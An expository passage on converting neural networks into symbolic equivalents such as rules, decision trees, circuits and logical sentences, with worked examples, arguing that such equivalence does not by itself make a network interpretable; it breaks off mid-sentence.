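# Symbolic equivalents of neural networks, and why equivalence does not imply interpretability

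## What the equivalence claim says

A symbolic equivalent of a neural network is a set of rules, a decision tree, a logical circuit or a computer program that gives the same output as the network on every input in some stated range. People often call neural networks black boxes because nobody can read the reason for a decision off the many numbers that make up a trained network. Mathematicians and computer scientists have shown that symbolic systems can match networks exactly or to any desired accuracy. Some authors conclude that the black-box label is a mistake, and others think this does not follow.

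### Networks and symbolic systems

A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025) set out the standard arithmetic in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*. A unit multiplies each value it receives by the connection's weight, adds up the products and adds its own constant, the bias, to get w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. It then applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. In the basic version this is a step function, which outputs 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Many networks instead use the rectified linear function, which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise; a unit that uses it is called a ReLU unit. Without a non-linear function, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum, however many units it had.

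Engineers usually arrange the units in layers. Each layer feeds the next, from the input layer through the hidden layers to the output layer. A network whose connections form no loops is called feed-forward. The network's state is the values of all its units at one moment. Training automatically adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the data, so no designer can say what a particular weight is for.

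A symbolic system combines discrete expressions using explicit rules. Examples include if-then rules, decision trees (questions in sequence, where each answer determines the next question), logic programs, circuits and computer code. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trace the idea back to Pāṇini's theories of language, around 500 BCE, and to Aristotle's logic. They also show how different symbolic systems and neural networks look. A linguist draws a sentence as a tree with words at the ends of the branches, while a network represents the same sentence as a vector, a list of numbers that might begin 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763, with no recognizable words.

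### A network of four units and a program of three lines

Odense and d'Avila Garcez give an example small enough to check by hand. On the symbolic side stands a logic program with two rules and one fact:

- C if A
- C if B
- A

The neural network has four units. A and B each feed a hidden unit h, and h feeds C. All three connections have weight 1. The bias of A is 1, and the biases of B, h and C are −1. Every unit uses the step function. In A, B and C, 1 means "true" and 0 means "false". Suppose the network starts with A false, B true, h at 0 and C true, and that all units update together from their previous values.

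| | A | B | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one update | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After two updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After three updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A and B have no inputs, so their sums equal their biases. A's bias is 1, so it switches on, and B's is −1, so it switches off. The hidden unit h receives 0 from A and 1 from B. Adding its bias of −1 gives 0, which just reaches the threshold, so h switches on. C receives 0 from h and has a bias of −1, so it switches off. In the next update, A's new value keeps h on, and h's new value brings C up to the threshold, so C switches on. After that nothing changes.

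The program's result matches the network's stable state. Evaluation starts with nothing assumed true. The fact makes A true, and the rule "C if A" then makes C true. No rule makes B true, so B counts as false, and another pass through the rules adds nothing. Logicians call this result, with A and C true and B false, the program's least fixed point. The network reaches this state from any starting values, since A and B settle after one update, h after two and C after three.

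A second way to use the same network is to hold A and B at chosen values and look only at C. Three of the four possible inputs switch C on, and the exception is when A and B are both false, so the output unit computes "A or B". That short formula is a symbolic equivalent in the plainest sense, and anyone can confirm it by checking all four cases.

The example is easier to interpret than the general case, partly because people decided that the state of unit A would stand for the truth of statement A. The arithmetic does not force that reading. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, the preprint of the same article, ask that the mapping from states to truth values be "natural" and not arbitrary. For instance, small changes in the state might have to stand for small changes in meaning. They impose no strict requirement, though, because the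 right constraint may depend on the context.

The example is also convenient because the program came first and the weights were picked to fit it. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) takes this direction, from program to network, much further. It replaces each elementary operation in a circuit with a small ReLU network that does the same job, which produces a network that mirrors the circuit. The paper calls this "a basic form" of interpretability, which seems fair for a network built this way. A trained network doesn't come with a circuit, so the argument about black boxes depends on the route from the network to the symbols.

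### Exact and approximate equivalence

Exact equivalence means that the symbolic system and the network give the same output on every input in the stated domain. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) offers an exact conversion from a network to a decision tree. The domain can be every input the network accepts or a much smaller set. In *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025), each run of the network, from coded input to decision, supplies the elements of one path through a tree. The paper claims equivalence only for a set of decisions that the network has computed.

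Approximation to accuracy ε is weaker: on the stated domain, the output of the symbolic system never differs from the network's by more than ε. Buckley, in *Approximation Paper*, states such a result for fuzzy expert systems, which are sets of if-then rules whose conditions can hold to a degree. Take any feed-forward network F whose units compute continuous functions and whose m inputs all lie between 0 and 1. Pick any ε greater than zero. Then there is a fuzzy expert system G such that |F(x) − G(x)| < ε for every x in that range. Networks can approximate fuzzy systems in the same way. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, make the corresponding point about decision trees, which can come as close as one likes to any continuous function and therefore to any network that computes one. (The step function jumps, so the four-unit network falls outside Buckley's result.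 It hardly needs it.)

One fixes the error tolerance ε before choosing the system, and a smaller ε may require a different, larger system. Suppose a network returns its one input, a number between 0 and 1, and we want to approximate it with a decision tree whose leaves each output a fixed number. To keep the error within 0.01, the tree needs 50 leaves, each covering an interval of length 0.02. To keep it within 0.001, the tree needs 500. If the input can be any real number, no finite tree of this kind can stay within a fixed error, because it has only finitely many outputs. A claim of approximation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the domain.

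A small error in a score can also change a decision. Suppose a bank approves loans with scores above 0.5. If a network outputs 0.503 and its approximation outputs 0.497, the two scores are within 0.01 of each other, but only the network's score leads to approval.

### From equivalence to readability

The inference that divides the literature has three steps:

1. Every neural network has a symbolic equivalent, either exact or to any chosen accuracy.
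2. Symbolic systems are readable.
3. So every neural network can be made readable.

Symbolic equivalents can be proved to exist, given the right conditions on the network and the domain. The disputed premise is that symbolic systems are readable, meaning that a person can use the description itself to answer questions about the system in reasonable time. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* comes close to asserting this premise when it says that symbolic techniques use languages with enough expressive power "for a human to understand the system's behaviours".

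Many symbolic systems are easy to read, including the three-line program above, but the inference holds only if whichever system the conversion produces is also readable. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, gives sparse linear models and shallow decision trees as examples of models that people can examine directly, and "sparse" and "shallow" both describe size. A neural network already consists of explicit formulas, and these do not by themselves make it interpretable. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) points out that a short equation describes each neuron, but the combination of thousands or millions of these equations hides whatever the whole might mean.

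Erasmus and colleagues object that a person may understand one of two isomorphic systems but not the other, even though the two have the same structure part for part. Similarly, someone can understand an English sentence without understanding its equivalent in a foreign language. They add that isomorphism can also help, because a person baffled by one system may understand an isomorphic one in a more familiar form.

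Some of the confusion arises because "interpretable" has different meanings in logic and machine learning. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* explains that in mathematical logic, interpreting a theory means translating it into another theory so that every theorem stays valid. An exact symbolic equivalent arguably meets a similar standard, which doesn't require that a person can understand the result. In machine learning, the word usually refers to what people can understand, but *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found no agreed meaning for it, and the neuroimaging survey still reports no formal definition.

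Lipton separated several notions that had all been called interpretability. The most useful for judging a symbolic equivalent are simulatability and decomposability.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton notes that this can mean two things for a decision tree, since the whole tree may be much larger than any one path through it. A tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions on every path can have more than a million end points. Someone could follow one case through it in a few minutes without ever getting an overview of the tree.

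A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a tree node that corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The requirement on inputs rules out some models that use heavily engineered or anonymous features. Anyone can simulate the three-line program, but it is decomposable only once somebody says what A, B and C are. Lipton doubts that rules or trees are interpretable merely because of their form.

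### Four demands on an explanation

Whether a symbolic equivalent is good enough depends on what someone wants to learn from it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) gives the example of a bank that uses machine learning to score loan applicants. The teller needs to know what to type in and what comes out. The applicant wants to know which of their circumstances affected the score. A regulator wants to know whether the system penalises people born abroad, and an engineer who has to fix such a penalty needs to know which internal variables produce it. Four demands are relevant to symbolic equivalents.

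1. To trace an output and answer "why" and "what if" about it. A refused applicant may ask what led to the refusal and whether a higher income would have changed it. Lipton, writing about European rules under which people should be able to contest automated decisions, concludes that an explanation must rest on claims that someone can show to be false, and that the decision must change if they are. The three-line program does well here: C is true because A is, and if someone deletes the fact A, C becomes false.

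2. To know what the parts stand for. A loan officer who sees the value 0.794 has to know that it indicates a high risk. Erasmus and colleagues imagine an explanation of a breast-scan classifier that mentions a variable v, which is of little use until somebody establishes that v is radiologically white tissue. Such a natural-language name is a label. The computation runs identically without it, so a conversion that preserves only the computation need not supply one.

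3. To know how the network itself computes. This is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of networks; *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the goal as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities. A pupil who adds and a pupil who has memorised the table give the same sums, and a symbolic equivalent has to match the network's outputs only. Looking inside the network is no quick fix either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an analysis may find one real pathway behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it.

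4. To foresee its behaviour on new inputs. Erasmus and colleagues cite the philosopher Henk de Regt, for whom a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". Running the rules on each new case would not meet that standard, and one could run the network just as well. Lipton recalls a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The data bore this out, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Had a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, the same patients would have received less of it, and someone able to foresee that could have objected in time.

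The positions in the dispute differ in how much weight they give these demands. One is that a network with a symbolic equivalent is not a black box, because people can follow, check and question rules in a way they cannot with weights. Another is that the equivalent exists but can be as hard to read as the network. Researchers who take a third position look for compact symbolic structure inside trained networks. McCoy and colleagues report finding it, but add that the networks they studied are only approximately symbolic.

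## How a network is turned into rules, trees and circuits

All sides of the dispute accept that symbolic equivalents exist, because the proofs show how to build them. The four main constructions are rules on a grid, a tree of on/off tests, a table or circuit over finitely many inputs, and the network's own arithmetic written out as a program. They require different conditions, and for the same network, one may produce a few lines while another produces more rules than any computer could store.

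A network with two hidden units is small enough to put through all four by hand. It takes two inputs, x and y, and computes

f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If both inputs are 0, the output is 0. If exactly one of them is 1 and the other is 0, the output is 1. If both are 1, the output is 2 − 2 = 0. This is the "exclusive or": one or the other, but not both. No single weighted sum can compute it, and Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations*, recall that it was a roadblock for early AI research for that reason. Between these four corners the output depends only on the sum x + y. It climbs from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, and falls back to 0 as the sum goes from 1 to 2.

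### Rules on a grid

The grid construction needs no access to the weights, only a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the network has d inputs, all between 0 and 1, so that the domain is [0,1]ᵈ. Suppose also that when no input changes by more than t, the output changes by at most L·t. Then anyone who can run the network can build an approximation to accuracy ε:

1. Cut the range of each input into equal intervals no longer than 2ε/L. This divides the domain into small cells.
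2. Run the network once at the centre of each cell.
3. For each cell, write one rule: if the inputs fall in this cell, output the value found at its centre.

Every input in a cell is within ε/L of the centre in each coordinate, so the network's output there differs from the rule's by at most L × ε/L = ε. Each coordinate needs L/(2ε) intervals, rounded up to a whole number, so ⌈L/(2ε)⌉ᵈ rules are enough for d coordinates.

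In the exclusive-or network, raising both inputs by t raises their sum by 2t, so L = 2. With ε = 0.05, the cells have sides of 0.05, which gives 20 intervals per input and 400 rules. One rule outputs 0.95 if x is at least 0.30 and below 0.35, and y is at least 0.70 and below 0.75. Inside that cell the network's output ranges from 0.90 to 1.00, so the rule is never off by more than 0.05.

For a larger ReLU network, nobody can find L by inspection, but the weights give an upper bound. Each unit's incoming weights are added up, ignoring signs, and the largest totals from each layer are multiplied together. For the exclusive-or network, this gives 2 × 3 = 6, three times the true value, which raises the number of rules needed for the guarantee from 400 to 3,600.

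The number of inputs affects the number of rules far more. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, each input is divided into 10 intervals, so two inputs give 100 rules and a 28 by 28 pixel image, with 784 inputs, gives 10⁷⁸⁴. Halving the permitted error multiplies the count by 4 for two inputs and by about 10²³⁶ for the image. These counts are always enough, but a particular network may need fewer rules because neighbouring cells with nearly the same output can share one.

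The grid gives a simple proof of Erasmus and colleagues' claim about decision trees and continuous functions, at least when the inputs are bounded. A tree can find the right cell by testing one input at a time.

### From ReLU units to a decision tree

A ReLU unit has only two modes. When it is on, it passes its weighted sum to the next layer, and when it is off, it passes zero. Once somebody knows which units are on, the rest of the network is nothing but multiplication and addition, and it collapses into a single linear formula. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, builds an algorithm on this:

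1. Take the units of the first hidden layer one by one. For each, test whether its weighted sum is above zero, and split the tree in two at that test.
2. On every branch, put in zero for the units that are off and the weighted sum for the units that are on. The sums in the next layer then become linear formulas in the original inputs.
3. Test those sums in the same way, and continue layer by layer.
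4. At the end of every path, write down the linear formula for the output.

The exclusive-or network has two hidden units, so the tree has two tests on each path and four leaves.

| Is x + y > 0? | Is x + y > 1? | Output at this leaf |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 2 − 2x − 2y (impossible) |
| Yes | No | x + y |
| Yes | Yes | 2 − x − y |

Any sum above 1 is also above 0, so one leaf can never be reached and we can remove it. The remaining three leaves reproduce the network exactly for every pair of real numbers, whereas the grid's 400 rules cover only a square and allow an error of 0.05.

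Adding a unit in a second layer shows why the tree's paths differ further down. Suppose this unit tests whether the exclusive-or output exceeds 0.5. Where only one hidden unit is on, the output is x + y, so the test passes if x + y is above 0.5. Where both are on, the output is 2 − x − y, so the test passes if x + y is below 1.5. Where both are off, the output is 0 and the test always fails. No input can reach three of the tree's eight leaves. Together, the other five give a yes exactly when x + y lies between 0.5 and 1.5, a condition that doesn't appear anywhere in the weights.

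Chu, Hu and colleagues had reached the same structure in a different form in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018). They list the states of all hidden units and call the list a configuration. All inputs with the same configuration lie in one flat-sided region, called a linear region, where the network applies one fixed linear formula before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The equivalent is then a flat list of rules, each with a set of inequalities as its condition and a linear classifier as its conclusion. A tree path is the same rule with its inequalities in a fixed order.

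Schlüter and colleagues use symbolic execution, a technique from software analysis. They run the network with symbols in place of numbers, follow both possibilities at every ReLU, and record the condition for each as a test in a tree. Then they delete tests whose answers follow from earlier ones and merge parts of the tree that compute the same thing. Even with these reductions, the worst-case size of the result grows exponentially with the size of the network.

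#### What the trees look like for trained networks

Aytekin trained a network to square numbers, using 5,000 examples with x between −2.5 and 2.5. It had two hidden layers of two units each. The units used a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies a negative sum by 0.3 instead of setting it to zero, so each unit still has two modes. Four units therefore give a tree with 2⁴ = 16 leaves. Many of these leaves were impossible to reach. For example, one path tested whether x < 0.32 after an earlier test had found x < −1.16, so no input could take the "no" branch. After he removed the redundant tests, five leaves remained.

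| Range of x | Output of the network |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This equivalent is easy to use. For x = 2 it gives 4.11, close to the true square, 4, but for x = 0 it gives −0.12, although no square is negative. For x = 10, far outside the training range, it gives about 31.9 instead of 100. Aytekin also points out that the ranges are asymmetric, so the network did not learn that a number and its negative have the same square.

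With one input, every test reduces to comparing x with a threshold, but this is no longer true with two. Aytekin's other example sorts points into two interlocking crescents, and the first test in its tree checks the sign of −0.98x − 0.49y + 0.95. Some of the tree's leaves contain no training points. The tree stores 39 numbers and the network stores 15, but the tree uses about 8 multiplications and additions per point on average, compared with the network's 25, because each point follows only one path.

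A network with N hidden units whose activation function has r straight pieces gives a tree with up to rᴺ leaves. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) works through a network with two ReLU units in its first hidden layer and three in its second. The first layer has four on/off patterns, adding one unit from the second layer doubles that to eight, and all five units make 32.

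The method extends to the layers that image networks use. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, a filter, at every position in an image. Monke and colleagues write it as an ordinary layer with repeated weights, so the algorithm can handle it. A single 3-by-3 filter fits into a 28-by-28 image at 26 × 26 = 676 positions, which adds 676 tests to every complete path. Pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each patch, become comparisons between pairs of values, and a patch of four values needs six comparisons. Aytekin gives similar derivations for skip connections, which carry values past a layer, and notes that normalization layers can be merged into the weights after training.

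#### Leaving out branches

Aytekin sees the equivalence as a way to tackle the black-box problem, but he concedes that the number of branches soon becomes intractable. A first layer with 64 units already gives 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion. He suggests deleting branches that no input could reach, which doesn't change the tree's output. He also suggests deleting branches that no training example reached, but only for applications that can treat any input that would reach them as invalid.

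Monke and colleagues turn this second remedy into a practical algorithm. Their program, RENTT, records which on/off patterns occur in the training data and builds only the branches for those patterns. On networks trained on three small data sets, the running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5. They project that a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. By the same projection, an earlier exact algorithm would take about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years.

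The paper calls the sparse tree mathematically equivalent to the network, but this is true only for inputs whose on/off pattern has a leaf in the tree. A leaf built from one training example matches the network exactly for every input with the same pattern, including unseen inputs. An input with a new pattern has no leaf until someone adds one. The new inputs that matter most, such as an unusual patient or a deliberately altered image, may be the most likely to lack a leaf.

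### Tables, logic programs and circuits

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a network running on one has only finitely many possible inputs of a given size. In principle, somebody could run the network on every one of them and record the outputs. The resulting truth table would be exactly equivalent to the network on those inputs, whatever the network's internal structure.

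If x and y can only be 0 or 1, the exclusive-or network has a table of four rows. Every row with output 1 can become one rule of a logic program. Writing A for "x is 1", B for "y is 1" and C for "the output is 1", the program is:

- C if A and not B
- C if B and not A

The same recipe works for any table with yes-or-no outputs. If an output has several bits, each bit gets its own set of rules.

A table describes a network only on the domain it covers, so two networks can share an exact symbolic equivalent on a small domain and disagree on a larger one. The exclusive-or network used by Schlüter and colleagues, which computes |x − y|, has the same four-row table as the network in this section, and so the same two-line program. But for x = y = 0.5, their network outputs 0 and the one in this section outputs 1.

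A rule need not cover just one row. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, convert networks whose inputs are categories, such as colours or occupations. Their example network decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big), so there are six possible inputs. One hidden unit computes

ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5),

where each word stands for 1 if it applies to the tomato and 0 if not. For a yellow tomato the sum is at most 1 + 2 − 5 = −2, so the unit is off whatever the size. The algorithm looks for such shortcuts. It adds features to a rule in a fixed order and stops as soon as the remaining ones can no longer affect whether the unit is on. It then combines the rules for individual units, layer by layer, into rules for the output. For the tomatoes the result is that red and medium means ripe, red and big means ripe,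 and anything else means unripe.

Lal and Mithal also tried this on real data. One network used nine features from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It had only nine hidden units, and the features allowed 108,864 combinations. The algorithm needed 12,802 rules to cover every combination for which the network predicted a high income. Only 553 of those rules applied to anyone in the training data. These agreed with the network on 99.2% of test cases, so they are a good approximation but not an equivalent. Some of the length comes from the fixed order of features, which can split one general rule into several narrower ones.

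Tables are impossible for larger domains. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ inputs of ten tokens, about the length of a short sentence, so a table of them would need about 10⁴⁷ rows. A table for 784-pixel images with 256 shades per pixel would need about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ rows. This is more than the grid's 10⁷⁸⁴ rules because the grid groups shades that the table lists separately.

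A logical circuit avoids the list. Its gates compute simple functions such as "and", "or" and "not", and hardware designers have long known how to add and multiply binary numbers with them. Converting a network means replacing each of its additions and multiplications with the matching circuit and connecting these circuits in the same way as the units. This is the reverse of the procedure in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*. Multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers by the school method takes about 1,400 gates. An image network with 784 inputs, 64 hidden units and 10 outputs performs 50,816 multiplications, which would take about 70 million gates, plus more for the additions. Chip makers routinely handle circuits of that size, but the table for the same network would be too large for anyone to write out.

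### Transformers as logical sentences

Tables and ordinary circuits handle inputs of one fixed size, but people use language models on texts of many lengths. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove that for each transformer in a certain class, a single logical sentence works for texts of every length. Transformers are the type of network behind most current language models. They use an operation called attention, in which each position in the text collects information from other positions through a weighted average.

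The sentences belong to first-order logic, which here makes statements about positions in a text using "for every position" and "there is a position". Merrill and Sabharwal add a majority quantifier, "for at least half of the positions". With it, one can describe the strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

- at least half of the positions hold an a,
- at least half of the positions hold a b, and
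- no b comes before an a.

The string aaaabbbb meets all three conditions. The string aaabbbbb has too few a's, and baaaabbb has a b in the wrong place.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof first converts the transformer into a circuit. They show that small circuits can simulate each component if they have threshold gates, which check whether the number of 1s among their inputs reaches a set value. They then join these circuits into one that has at most as many gates as the number of components times the size of the largest component circuit, and whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the text. They also show that a simple procedure can generate the right circuit for any length. Barrington, Immerman and Straubing had proved in 1990 that circuits of this kind define the same functions as sentences with majority quantifiers, so the transformer can also be written as such a sentence.

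The theorem covers "log-precision" transformers, in which the number of bits per number may grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Chiang and colleagues had already found a logic for transformers with a fixed number of bits, but such transformers cannot spread their attention evenly over a very long text, because each position's share eventually rounds to zero. The distinction has little practical effect for now, since Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that ordinary 16-bit numbers allow even attention over about 100 million tokens. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), logic without majority quantifiers is enough for transformers with "hard" attention, which selects the highest-scoring positions instead of averaging over many, but it is too weak for the usual averaging kind.

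The theorem guarantees that a sentence exists, but not that anyone could use it. Merrill and Sabharwal leave translating a real language model for future work. They conjecture that nesting quantifiers two deep is always enough, but a sentence with little nesting can still be enormously long. One of their corollaries shows that, for any input, the transformer's yes-or-no answer equals one binary digit of the quotient of two whole numbers, which logical formulas define from the input. This description of a large network is short only because all the complexity is in the definitions of the two numbers.

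Every transformer in the class has a matching sentence, but Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences have no matching transformer.

### The network written out as a program

The remaining construction is so simple that it is easy to overlook. A network is already a series of arithmetic instructions, and anyone with the weights can write them down. For the exclusive-or network the program is:

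```
h1 = max(0, 1·x + 1·y + 0)
h2 = max(0, 1·x + 1·y − 1)
output = 1·h1 − 2·h2 + 0
```

This already counts as a symbolic system. It has nine constants, one for each of the network's six weights and three biases. The image network with 64 hidden units would have 50,890. A programmer would put the constants in a file and write a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the maximum for each unit in turn. The same loop would work for a network that classifies handwritten digits and one of the same shape that classifies clothes, because everything each network learned from its data would be in its file of constants.

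To match the original network to the last bit, the program has to add the numbers in the same order and round them the same way, because computers round after each step. The tree can also give slightly different outputs, because it multiplies weights together in advance. Monke and colleagues therefore report that the outputs of their trees and networks agree up to machine precision.

This construction makes the existence claim almost trivial, because any network that runs on a computer is already being run by a program with the same outputs. We therefore learn little about a particular network from knowing that it has a symbolic equivalent. The decision tree adds an explicit list of which inputs lead to which formula. Someone reading the three-line program has to work out that the output starts to fall once x + y passes 1, while the tree includes that threshold as one of its tests. Writing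 out the tree is easy for the exclusive-or network, but for the image network it means expanding 50,890 constants into as many as 2⁶⁴ branches.

### Limits of the theorems

Aytekin says that any network with any activation function has an exactly equivalent decision tree. For smooth activation functions, this is true only if the tree is allowed to be infinite. For example, the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. No part of it is straight, so a tree with finitely many leaves, each with a linear formula, cannot reproduce it exactly. Aytekin acknowledges that even one such unit makes the tree infinitely wide, and that such a tree may not be useful.

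Replacing the curve with straight pieces gives a finite tree, but the tree only approximates the network, and it grows faster than a tree for ReLU. With ten pieces per unit, 64 units give up to 10⁶⁴ leaves, compared with about 10¹⁹ for ReLU. A smooth function in the output layer does not cause this problem, because Monke and colleagues apply it to the result of the leaf's linear formula. The circuit and the written-out program can handle smooth functions anywhere in the network, since they only need to match the computer's rounded values for the curve.

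The grid needs a bounded domain, as does the earlier tree whose leaves each output a fixed number. The ReLU tree doesn't, because the formulas in its outermost leaves apply to inputs of any size. The grid also needs a finite L, which networks of step-function units, such as the four-unit example, generally lack because their outputs can jump.

Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time, and their units receive their own earlier values as additional inputs. Aytekin "unrolls" these networks, as do Monke and colleagues, by making a separate copy of the network for each time step. The depth of the tree is the depth for one step times the number of steps. Ten ReLU units running for 20 steps require 200 tests on each path and up to 2²⁰⁰ leaves, about 10⁶⁰. If the sequence length has no limit, unrolling cannot produce a finite tree.

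A recurrent network with finite precision has a finite number of possible states. If ten units each hold a 16-bit number, the network has at most 2¹⁶⁰ states, about 10⁴⁸. A table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input would cover sequences of any length, but it would be too large to build. With unlimited precision, a finite table is not guaranteed to exist, because a single unit's value could store an ever-growing record of the past.

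Language models that write text have a similar loop, since each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers a transformer that reads a text and gives one answer, such as a prediction of the next token. They note that their proof no longer works once the model adds its own output to the text and continues. For a chatbot, the theorem therefore provides a logical equivalent of each step but not of the whole reply.

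## The case that a symbolic equivalent explains the network

In their 1997 paper *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?*, Benítez, Castro and Requena proved that a network with one layer of sigmoid hidden units computes exactly the same function as a set of fuzzy if-then rules. In their view, the rules explain what the network does, because each has conditions that people can put into words, such as "x is greater than about 2". Benítez and colleagues concluded that people need no longer see these networks as black boxes.

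Later versions of the argument use decision trees and circuits instead of fuzzy rules. The most convincing version doesn't require anyone to read the symbolic equivalent.

### Sigmoid units as fuzzy rules

The sigmoid of a sum u is σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which can serve as the degree to which a fuzzy condition holds. A sigmoid unit gives one degree for its whole weighted sum, whereas a readable rule needs a separate condition for each input. Benítez and colleagues connected the two with a new operator:

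a∗b = ab / (ab + (1−a)(1−b))

The operator multiplies the odds of a and b. A degree of 0.8, for example, has odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. The odds of σ(u) are eᵘ, and eᵘ × eᵛ = eᵘ⁺ᵛ, so σ(u)∗σ(v) = σ(u + v).

Suppose one input adds 1.39 to a unit's sum and another adds 0.85. Separately, they give degrees of about 0.8 and 0.7, with odds of 4 and 2.33. The product of the odds is 9.33, which corresponds to a degree of about 0.90. Adding the inputs first gives the same result, because σ(1.39 + 0.85) = σ(2.24) is also about 0.90. Each hidden unit can therefore be written as one rule, with one condition per input, joined by ∗. A bias contributes one more, constant degree. The rule's conclusion is the amount the unit adds to the output when it is fully on.

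This does make the inputs' contributions clearer by putting them all on the same scale, where 0.5 is neutral, higher values push the unit up and lower values pull it down. Degrees of 0.8 and 0.2 cancel exactly. The operator also has a sensible meaning, because it combines degrees the way someone who starts with even odds should combine two independent pieces of evidence.

But the operator is neither "and" nor "or". Fuzzy logic commonly uses the smaller degree for "and" and the larger for "or", which would give 0.7 and 0.8 in the example, while the operator gives 0.90. Ten conditions that each hold to degree 0.6 combine to 0.98. A unit with 100 inputs becomes a rule with 100 conditions. To find the rule's result, a person has to multiply 100 odds, which is the unit's original addition in another notation, so the rule is about as easy to read as the unit.

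A more recent result shows how little an equality of this kind can require. Bede, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *For Which Activation Functions, Any Neural Network Is Equivalent to a Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy System*, consider systems in which each rule has a degree and an output, and the final answer is the average of the outputs weighted by the degrees. If a network's output f(v) always lies between −B and B, two rules are enough:

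- if (f(v) + B)/2B, then B
- if (B − f(v))/2B, then −B

With B = 1 and a network output of 0.5, the first rule holds to degree 0.75 and the second to degree 0.25. The weighted average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which matches the network's output. The proof works for a network of any size, but the rules' conditions contain f itself, so applying the rules requires running the network first. Bede and colleagues are more cautious than Benítez and colleagues. They call the translation into fuzzy rules a possible first step towards explaining the network, and say that it may not yet be a convincing explanation.

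### Aytekin's two abstracts

In 2022, Aytekin revived the 1997 conclusion by converting networks into decision trees. In the abstract of his paper's first version, dated 11 October, he wrote that the equivalence shows networks to be "interpretable by design" and makes the black-box view "obsolete". In the third version, two weeks later, he wrote only that the work "paves the way to tackle their black-box nature". He still claimed an exact equivalence but drew a weaker conclusion from it. He also kept the claim that the trees provide interpretability, which is reasonable for his examples, since anyone can use the five-leaf tree for the squaring network.

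*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves the tree result for feed-forward ReLU networks and suggests using the tree's tests as the basic statements of a propositional logic. In the exclusive-or network, let P stand for "x + y > 0" and Q for "x + y > 1". Then "if Q, then P" is always true, which rules out the tree's impossible leaf. A computer can make the same kind of inference with far more statements than a person could follow.

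### Questions that a computer can answer

A refused loan applicant might ask what would have changed the decision. If an algorithm can find the answer in an equivalent decision tree, the applicant can read that one-line answer and ignore the tree. On this argument, even a symbolic equivalent with thousands of parts is valuable, because computers can search it reliably.

A single neuron from Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, is enough to show how this works. Its inputs A, B and C are each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. Suppose that A means the applicant has a steady income, B that they have savings, C that they have missed a payment, and that an output of 1 means approval. The neuron is equivalent to this decision diagram:

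1. Test A, then B.
2. If both are true, approve. If both are false, refuse.
3. If only one is true, test C. Approve if C is false and refuse if it is true.

A tree would need two copies of the test on C, one for each way of reaching it, and the diagram merges them.

An algorithm counts the kinds of applicant the neuron approves by working backwards from the end. At the test on C, half of the cases lead to approval. If A is true, the half of cases with B true are all approved and the other half go on to C, so the share approved is ½ + ¼ = ¾. If A is false, the share is ¼. The overall share is ½, or four of the eight possible applicants. The calculation also shows that a steady income raises the share from ½ to ¾.

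The same approach shows how secure a decision is. Take an approved applicant with an income, savings and no missed payments. At each test, the algorithm records the fewest changes that would lead from there to a refusal:

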